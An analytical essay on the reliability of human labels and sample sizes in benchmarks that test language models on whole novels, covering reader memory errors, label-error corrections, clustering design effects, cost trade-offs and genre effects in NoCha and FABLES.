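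Doolen and Radvansky excluded 70 of the 300 people they had recruited, including 48 who had seen films of all four novels they had read and nine who had not read any of the novels all the way through. A project using famous books could ask applicants which books they have finished and which films they have seen. Applying the same film rule might exclude about one applicant in six, but it would avoid mistakes like the one about *Gatsby*.

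Events closely tied to the rest of the plot are easier to remember. Parra and Radvansky (2026), in *Different kinds of causality in event cognition*, reanalysed the data on the four novels, counting each event's causes and consequences separately. Consequences mattered more. When their number rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a correct answer rose by 18%, compared with 7% for causes. They attribute this to readers thinking back to an event when they reach its consequence, which strengthens their memory of it. But events with many consequences may also be more striking.

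An event's place in the book had a less consistent effect. In the first experiment, the odds of a correct answer fell by 22% for each standard deviation later in the novel that the event occurred. In a second experiment, the 201 participants showed no clear effect on the first day, but it appeared when they retook the test a day later.

People seem to forget incidental details faster than main events. Sacripante, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, had 232 people listen to two stories, 73 and 59 words long, and retell them straight away and again up to a month later. In one story, a father and son ride a bicycle downhill and find that the brakes don't work. The researchers counted the ride and the broken brakes as gist, and the fact that the boy was sitting on the handlebars as a peripheral detail. Over a month, people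 forgot the peripheral details faster. With stories this short, the result is weak evidence about novels by itself, but it fits what Stanhope and colleagues found for *Hard Times*.

People who retold the stories in the meantime remembered more of both the gist and the details. Readers who have reviewed a book or discussed it with friends may therefore be better recruits than people who read it once and did neither.

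This suggests that prior readers will usually be right about the main characters and turning points. They are more likely to be wrong about a minor character's name, the length of an engagement, or an incident that doesn't affect the rest of the story.

What readers remember also depends on how a project asks. In interviews for *Forgetting Fiction*, a study of reading groups in South London, people usually remembered the experience of reading, such as the pleasure of it or the bus they read on, better than the books themselves. The interviewers asked open questions about the first or last novel a person had read. A claim about a specific event gives the reader far more cues for recall than an open question does.

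### The judgements most at risk

Details mentioned only once are easy to forget because nothing later in the book reminds the reader of them. Some of the NoCha pairs that one or two sentences can settle must depend on such details. These details are also among the easiest to look up. A search for "engaged" would probably have led the second reader to the right answer, but a reader who feels sure may not search.

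The order of events is harder to judge. Doolen and Radvansky found that memory for time was relatively weak, and checking claims one by one may miss a mistake in the order, because every claim in a summary can be true while the summary puts two events the wrong way round. In their comments on whole summaries, FABLES readers complained about chronology in 33% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. Readers can search the text to see which event comes first, but in a novel with flashbacks, the order on the page may differ from the order in which things happened.

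Forgetting is most likely to distort judgements about omissions. A reader can look up a false claim in the book, but when a summary leaves out a death, it contains no phrase to search for. A reader who has forgotten the death won't notice that it is missing, so the summary will seem more complete than it is.

Readers said that key events were missing from 33% to 65% of the FABLES summaries, depending on the model, and that significant details were missing from 17% to 39%. These are probably underestimates. The readers didn't list every omission, so Kim and colleagues recorded only whether a summary had each type of omission.

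The readers' comments also appear to have missed things that the claim-by-claim check picked up. Readers commented on factual problems in a little under three quarters of the summaries, but about 96% had at least one claim that readers had not marked faithful. There was no claim-by-claim check for omissions, so the figures on omissions rest entirely on the comments.

Uneven memory could also affect readers' judgements of emphasis. Readers said that at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries overemphasized the ending, compared with 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's. If people remember beginnings best, they will notice a neglected beginning more readily than a neglected ending, which could inflate both figures. Uneven memory is less likely to explain the difference between the models, because the same readers judged both.

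### What each safeguard catches

The searchable text in FABLES helps readers check names, dates and other details they know they have forgotten, but doesn't help much with details they are wrongly sure of. Because the former students of *Hard Times* could generally tell when they were right, a project could ask readers how confident they are in each label and have them look up the doubtful ones. This would cost less than requiring a quotation for every claim, but would miss mistakes that readers are confident about.

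Requiring quotations also catches some confident mistakes, and it seems to have worked fairly well in one respect, since FABLES readers must have rejected true claims very rarely. They marked only 2.1% of the claims by Claude 3 Opus unfaithful. If they had wrongly rejected 2.6% of its true claims, that figure would have been higher even if the model had made no mistakes. The figure doesn't show how often they accepted false claims.

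Quotations can also mislead. A reader who believes the couple were engaged for three years might quote, as proof, a passage saying only that they have been together for three years.

A fresh reading prevents most forgetting. The volunteer who read a book just to check NoCha's claims judged them straight after finishing it. OpenAI's contractors had the further advantage of having written their own summaries, which gave them a list of important events to compare with the models' versions and probably made omissions easier to spot. Prior readers could similarly go through the chapters and list the main events before they see a summary. This would take much less time than rereading, though they could still overlook an event they had forgotten. Readers who misunderstand a scene will still get it wrong, however recently they read it.

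A second reader can catch misunderstandings as well as lapses of memory, as long as both readers don't make the same mistake, which they might if they have seen the same film adaptation. A disagreement doesn't show which reader is right, and in the case of the engagement the second reader was wrong. Someone has to settle each dispute by going back to the book.

Paired claims show which detail to check, though they don't reveal whether the labels have been swapped. If two claims differ only on whether an engagement lasted two years or three, anyone with the text can search for the answer. Second readers may make more recall errors than the writers because they can't choose which topics the claims cover.

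Researchers could also let readers review their answers the next day, which would take little time. Parra and Radvansky report that when people took the same test on a novel again 24 hours later, they gained more correct answers than they lost. This is modest evidence that a review would help, because these people had read the novels years before.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a model labels true/false claims correctly with probability *a*, and that readers have given the wrong label to a share *e* of the claims. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, its measured accuracy is

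a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 4 in 152 labels are wrong (*e* is about 2.6%), a model that is right 90% of the time scores 87.9%, and one that is right 99% of the time scores 96.4%. This value of *e* is pessimistic for NoCha because it comes from counting every disagreement as a wrong label. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Answers marked wrong | Marked wrong but actually right |
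|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 73.7% | 263 | 20 |
| 90% | 87.9% | 121 | 24 |
| 99% | 96.4% | 36 | 26 |

As models become more accurate, their own mistakes become much rarer, but the number of right answers marked wrong barely changes. Wrong labels account for fewer than one in twelve apparent errors at 75% accuracy, but nearly three quarters at 99%. A researcher who studied the strongest model's apparent errors to find out what it still gets wrong would mostly be studying the readers' mistakes.

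Wrong labels also hide progress. If a model's accuracy improves from 98% to 99%, its true error rate halves, but its measured error rate falls only from 4.5% to 3.6%. Even a perfect model would score only 97.4%. If 1.3% of the labels were wrong, which is more realistic, more than half the apparent errors of a 99% accurate model would still be mistakes in the labels.

A project that knows *e* can correct for it. If *m* is the measured accuracy, the true accuracy is

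a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e).

The correction raises a measured 95% to 97.5%. But the project has to estimate *e* from a small number of double-checked claims, and the correction assumes that models and readers make mistakes independently.

That assumption can fail, because a model trained on writing about the film of *The Great Gatsby* might make the same mistake as a reader who has seen the film, and would then get credit for a wrong answer. A 90% accurate model would score 92.6% if all the wrong labels fell on claims it also got wrong, and 87.4% if they all fell on claims it got right. Readers are probably most often wrong about obscure details, and models may be too if they have trouble finding such details in a long text.

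NoCha scores whole pairs, and a reader's recall error usually reverses both labels. If this had happened to 2.6% of the pairs, GPT-4o's true score in 2024 would have been about 57.3% instead of the reported 55.8%. The difference hardly matters for a model so far below human accuracy, but a model that labelled 99% of the pairs correctly would score only about 96.4%, slightly below the 97.4% reported for people.

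Strong models also make wrong labels easier to find. In the example with 1,000 claims, a project testing the 99% accurate model could find 26 mistakes in its labels by checking only the 36 answers marked wrong. Readers should check these against the text without knowing which answer came from the model. The project should do the same with the answers marked wrong for every other model it compares, because correcting only the labels that one model's answers contradict would favour that model.

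## What a few dozen books can show

FABLES contains 3,158 labelled claims from 26 books and 14 readers. Claims about one book share its difficulty and its reader, so they carry less information than the same number of claims spread over many books. A margin of error that ignores this clustering is too small.

### How much a claim is worth

The design effect measures how much clustering inflates the variance of an average:

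1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of claims per book and r is the correlation between claims about the same book. If r is 0, claims about one book are no more alike than claims about different books. If r is 1, all the claims about a book turn out the same way, so one claim per book would have been enough. The effective sample size is the total number of claims divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent claims that would give an equally precise average.

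The value of r is uncertain, so these examples assume 0.1. NoCha has 14.94 pairs per book, which gives a design effect of 1 + 13.94 × 0.1 = 2.39, so its 1,001 pairs are worth about 420 independent ones. Each model in FABLES has about 632 claims, or 24.3 per book, which gives a design effect of 3.33, so those claims are worth about 190 independent ones.

The standard error of a score p based on n independent claims is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table shows this error for a score of 50%, where it is largest, and includes two of the datasets about well-known books under the same assumption.

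| Dataset | Items | Books | Effective number | Standard error if independent | Standard error with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoCha | 1,001 | 67 | 420 | 1.6 points | 2.4 points |
| FABLES, one model | 632 | 26 | 190 | 2.0 points | 3.6 points |
| NovelQA | 2,305 | 89 | 660 | 1.0 points | 1.9 points |
| PRELUDE | 795 | 13 | 110 | 1.8 points | 4.7 points |

For a model with 78% of its FABLES claims marked faithful, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 3.0 points. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so it grows from about 3 points either way to about 6.

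However many claims a reader judges, one book is worth at most 1/r independent claims, which is ten in this example. The 26 books in FABLES could therefore be worth at most 260 per model. In NoCha, Catherine Chidgey's *Pet* has 46 pairs, which are worth about 8.4 independent pairs, while the usual 15 pairs for a book are worth 6.3.

NoCha's effective size is smaller still because its pairs are spread unevenly across books. A few books supply so many that the average pair belongs to a book with about 20 pairs. Using 20 in place of 15 lowers the effective number of pairs from 420 to about 350.

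Karpinska and colleagues provide a rough check on the assumed correlation. They fitted a statistical model to the results of six commercial models, allowing some pairs to be harder than others and some readers to write harder pairs. Differences between readers accounted for only about 3% of the variance left unexplained by the statistical model's fixed effects, which implies a correlation of about 0.03 between two pairs by the same reader. But readers covered an average of about three books each, and this figure leaves out differences in difficulty between one reader's books. The correlation within a book is probably higher, and 0.1 is a reasonable guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If it is 0.05, NoCha is equivalent to about 590 independent pairs, and a model's FABLES claims to about 290 independent claims. If it is 0.2, the equivalents are about 265 and 110.

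To calculate their error bars, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI averaged the ratings within each of the 40 books and then took the standard error of those averages, which is s/√40, where s is their standard deviation. Each version of the model had three summaries per book and two readers to rate them, or about 240 ratings in all. Treating these as independent observations would have counted each book's difficulty six times instead of once. The team also didn't need to guess how strongly the ratings within a book were correlated, because the spread of the averages already reflects that.

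This method still assumes that the books are independent, which is less certain when one person reads several. In FABLES, one strict reader could lower the scores of two or three books. A project with so few readers should also check whether its results change when it leaves out each reader in turn.

### More books or more claims

A project with a fixed budget has to decide how many claims to collect about each book before moving on to the next. Let C be the cost of adding a book, including any paid reading, and c the cost of judging one claim. A book with m claims costs C + mc and is worth m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent claims. The cost of one effective claim is therefore

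(C + mc)(1 + (m − 1)r) / m.

With too few claims per book, the project spends most of its money on reading. With too many, it pays for judgements that add little. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the best number:

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − r)/r].

Costs can be measured in hours instead of dollars if everyone earns the same wage. With r at 0.1, the second factor is 9. If a project pays for 12 hours of reading, as OpenAI did, and each claim takes five and a half minutes, as in FABLES, C/c is 720/5.5, or about 131. The best number of claims per book is then √(131 × 9), or about 34. If the project instead hires someone who has already read the book, and we assume that finding and briefing them takes an hour, C/c falls to about 11 and the best number to about 10.

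The next table shows how many minutes of work one effective claim takes under each arrangement.

| Claims per book | Prior reader | Paid reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 209 |
| 10 | 22 | 147 |
| 20 | 25 | 120 |
| 34 | 31 | 115 |
| 60 | 45 | 121 |
| 120 | 77 | 148 |

A project doesn't need to use exactly the best number of claims per book. With paid reading, anything from 20 to 60 claims costs at most about 5% more than the minimum. But a prior reader who judges 120 claims costs three and a half times as much per effective claim as one who judges ten, so with prior readers it is better to use many books with few claims each. If r is 0.05, the best numbers rise to 14 claims for prior readers and 50 for paid reading. If r is 0.2, they fall to 7 and 23.

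FABLES readers judged for about 286 hours in total. In the same time, people who had already read the books could judge ten claims per book for about 149 books, which gives about 785 effective claims. Paying people to read the books first and judge 34 claims per book would cover only 19 books and give about 150 effective claims. Recruitment would probably become harder well before the 149th book, and the assumed hour per reader doesn't allow for that.

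These figures apply to a test of one model, or to a benchmark like NoCha that tests every model on the same claims. NoCha's average of 15 pairs per book is close to the best number for prior readers, although the researchers stopped there because they were running out of good pairs. In FABLES, each claim came from one model's summary, so the readers divided their time among five models. The formula gives only four or five claims per model and book there, but the readers judged about 24.

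If FABLES readers had judged five random claims from each summary, the project could have covered about 95 books instead of 26, allowing the same hour per book for recruitment. Each model's claims would then have been equivalent to about 340 independent ones instead of 190. But the researchers would have had to find readers for 69 more books and buy the copies. They also wanted to know whether whole summaries were free of errors, which a sample of five claims can't establish. Researchers who mainly want to rank models could reasonably give up that information.

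### Readers' tastes decide the genres

Adding more books of the same kind makes a score more precise but not more representative. The books in FABLES and NoCha were whatever the readers had been reading. All 18 of NoCha's Upwork readers were women, and only nine of its 63 new books are by men. The data can't show whether men would have judged the same claims differently. But the choice of readers affects which genres are in the test, and scores differ by genre.

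Karpinska and colleagues sorted 65 of the 67 books by setting. The six commercial models correctly labelled 56.4% of pairs about historical fiction (realistic books set before the Second World War) and 46.8% of pairs about realistic books set later. They correctly labelled 38.8% of pairs about speculative fiction, which includes fantasy, science fiction and ghost stories. The researchers suggest that models can use general knowledge about the real world when a book is set in it. In 2021, OpenAI's contractors had similarly reported that summaries of science fiction and fantasy were often poor because the model left out essential details of the invented world.

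The mix of genres, which can depend on the tastes of the readers a project hires, can move a score by more than the sampling error. GPT-4o got 59.0% on contemporary fiction and 44.2% on speculative fiction. If four fifths of the pairs had been about contemporary books and the rest about speculative ones, it would have scored about 56%. With the proportions reversed, it would have scored about 47%.

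Other differences between the books could explain part of this gap. The speculative books were longer, averaging 148,000 tokens against 115,000 for the contemporary ones, and readers may find it easier to write difficult claims about an invented world.

The figure for historical fiction is especially uncertain. It rests on 67 pairs, about as many as four or five average books supply, and some models could attempt only 37 of them. Most of the pairs come from classics such as *Anne of Green Gables* and *The Great Gatsby*, which the models had almost certainly seen in training, so the high score could reflect contamination. GPT-4o's results don't clearly support that explanation, because it got 11 of 15 pairs right for *Gatsby* and 15 of the other 22 historical pairs it attempted, nearly the same rate. But 22 pairs from a few books are too few to show whether contamination raised the score.

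Non-fiction seems easier to summarise than fiction. The six non-fiction titles in OpenAI's test ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th out of 40 by the average rating of the model-written summaries. If ratings had nothing to do with the kind of book, six particular titles would all land in the top eleven in only about one of every 8,300 random rankings. Wu and colleagues nevertheless call this weak evidence about fiction and non-fiction. Their caution is reasonable, because the result is convincing evidence that these six books got better summaries but is little help in explaining why. Several are about famous people or events, so the model may already have known much of the story. *A Promised Land*, for example, covers a presidency that ended four years before the book came out.

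Differences in the share of non-fiction also make projects hard to compare. Non-fiction made up 15% of OpenAI's sample but only one book in FABLES, so the same model would probably have received different average ratings in the two.

Researchers can choose books by a fixed rule, as OpenAI did, only if they pay for the reading or can find a prior reader for every title. A compromise is to recruit prior readers of any title until each genre has a set number of books, turning down more romances or thrillers once those genres are full. Researchers can also publish separate scores for each genre, so that others can weight them to suit the books they care about.

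### Studies that shrink to a few books

Running models on whole books can cost enough to make later experiments much smaller, even after a project has paid its readers. When Kim and colleagues tested whether models could replace human checkers, they used only seven of their 26 books, all under 125,000 tokens, to save money. Of the 723 claims in the test, only 69 were unfaithful, the kind a checker most needs to catch.

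With about ten unfaithful claims per book and the same assumed correlation, those 69 claims give about as much information as 37 independent ones. If a checker caught half of them, the 95% margin of error on its success rate would be about 16 points either way. The test could show that the best checker was far from reliable, but it couldn't distinguish a checker that caught 50% of unfaithful claims from one that caught 60%.

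The results for a single model's summaries were even less certain. The best checker scored 0 at finding unfaithful claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. But Claude 3 Opus made few such claims, and at its usual rate seven summaries would contain only about three. The researchers warn against relying on these per-model scores.

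The NoCha researchers also used a small trial, with 176 pairs from ten books, to choose the instructions for their models. GPT-4o got 88 pairs right when it explained its reasoning before answering, 87 when it gave only an answer, and 85 when it answered first and explained afterwards. Claude 3 Opus got 70 right with every version, though not always the same 70. The researchers chose the version that put the explanation first. This did little harm, since the versions performed almost equally, but the trial doesn't show that explaining first helps.

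One of NoCha's main findings depends on even fewer pairs. The commercial models were right on 59.8% of pairs that one or two sentences can settle and on 41.6% of those that require reasoning over the whole book. The first figure comes from 82 answers, but these are six models' answers to the same 15 pairs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 12 of the 13 short-evidence pairs it answered. Without it, the other five models were right on 53.6% of the short-evidence pairs and 41.4% of the whole-book pairs. GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on both kinds. The finding is plausible, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

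Cost still limits samples in 2026, and it was one reason Ferstler and colleagues used only the openings of 15 novels in their translation study.

### Which differences hold up

Comparing two models on the same books is more reliable than estimating either model's score for novels in general. A difficult book lowers both models' scores, and much of that effect cancels out when a researcher subtracts one score from the other.

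In NoCha, only large gaps between models were statistically significant. Karpinska and colleagues compared every model with every other on the 354 pairs that all six commercial models answered, adjusting for differences in difficulty between pairs and for the number of comparisons. All eight gaps of 9.9 points or more were significant, and none of the seven gaps of 8.2 points or less was. GPT-4o, the highest scorer, led Claude 3 Opus, the second highest, by 7.4 points. The p-value was 0.14, meaning that a gap this large would arise fairly often between equally good models. NoCha therefore showed that GPT-4o was better than four of the other five models, but not that it was the best.

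Even these tests may slightly overstate the certainty of their results, because they allow for books that are hard for every model but not for books that suit one model better than another. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo both got 26 of 37 historical pairs right, but GPT-4o was 19 points ahead on contemporary fiction. The tie may be chance, but if models do have different strengths, the ranking depends partly on which genres the readers like.

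In FABLES, annotators marked 90.9% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, 12.7 points more than for GPT-4, the next best model. This lead is convincing, at about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference with r at 0.1, even without allowing for the two models having summarised the same books. GPT-4 Turbo's 6.1-point lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo is 2.4 standard errors if every claim is independent, which passes the usual significance test, but only about 1.4 after correcting for clustering. Comparing the two models book by book might still confirm the smaller lead, because it would remove the variation caused by some books being harder for both models.

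Small samples are also useful when researchers change one thing and keep the claims the same. NoCha includes four collections of stories or essays, with 69 claim pairs that each concern a single piece. Claude 3 Opus got 44 pairs right when it received only the relevant piece and 26 when it received the whole collection. Because the claims were identical, their difficulty can't explain the drop. This is strong evidence that the extra text made the model less accurate on these collections, but four are too few to show how large the effect would be on other collections.

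A few dozen books provide much less evidence about how a book's properties affect a model. For GPT-4o, the correlation between a book's length and accuracy was −0.02, but the model could attempt only about 40 of the books, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.29. Length could matter a fair amount in either direction. GPT-4o also couldn't take in the longest books, where any effect of length would probably be easiest to see. Only 64 of NoCha's pairs are about books of more than 180,000 tokens, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the few models that could take them in, answered just 30.

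All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the gaps between them were often wide. As models approach perfect scores, the gaps narrow and a project needs more books to measure them. If one model is right on 95% of pairs and another on 97%, each would have to answer about 770 independent pairs for the difference to equal two standard errors. With 15 pairs per book and r at 0.1, that takes about 120 books, nearly twice as many as NoCha had at first. Testing both models on the same pairs would lower the number by an amount that depends on how often they make the same mistakes.
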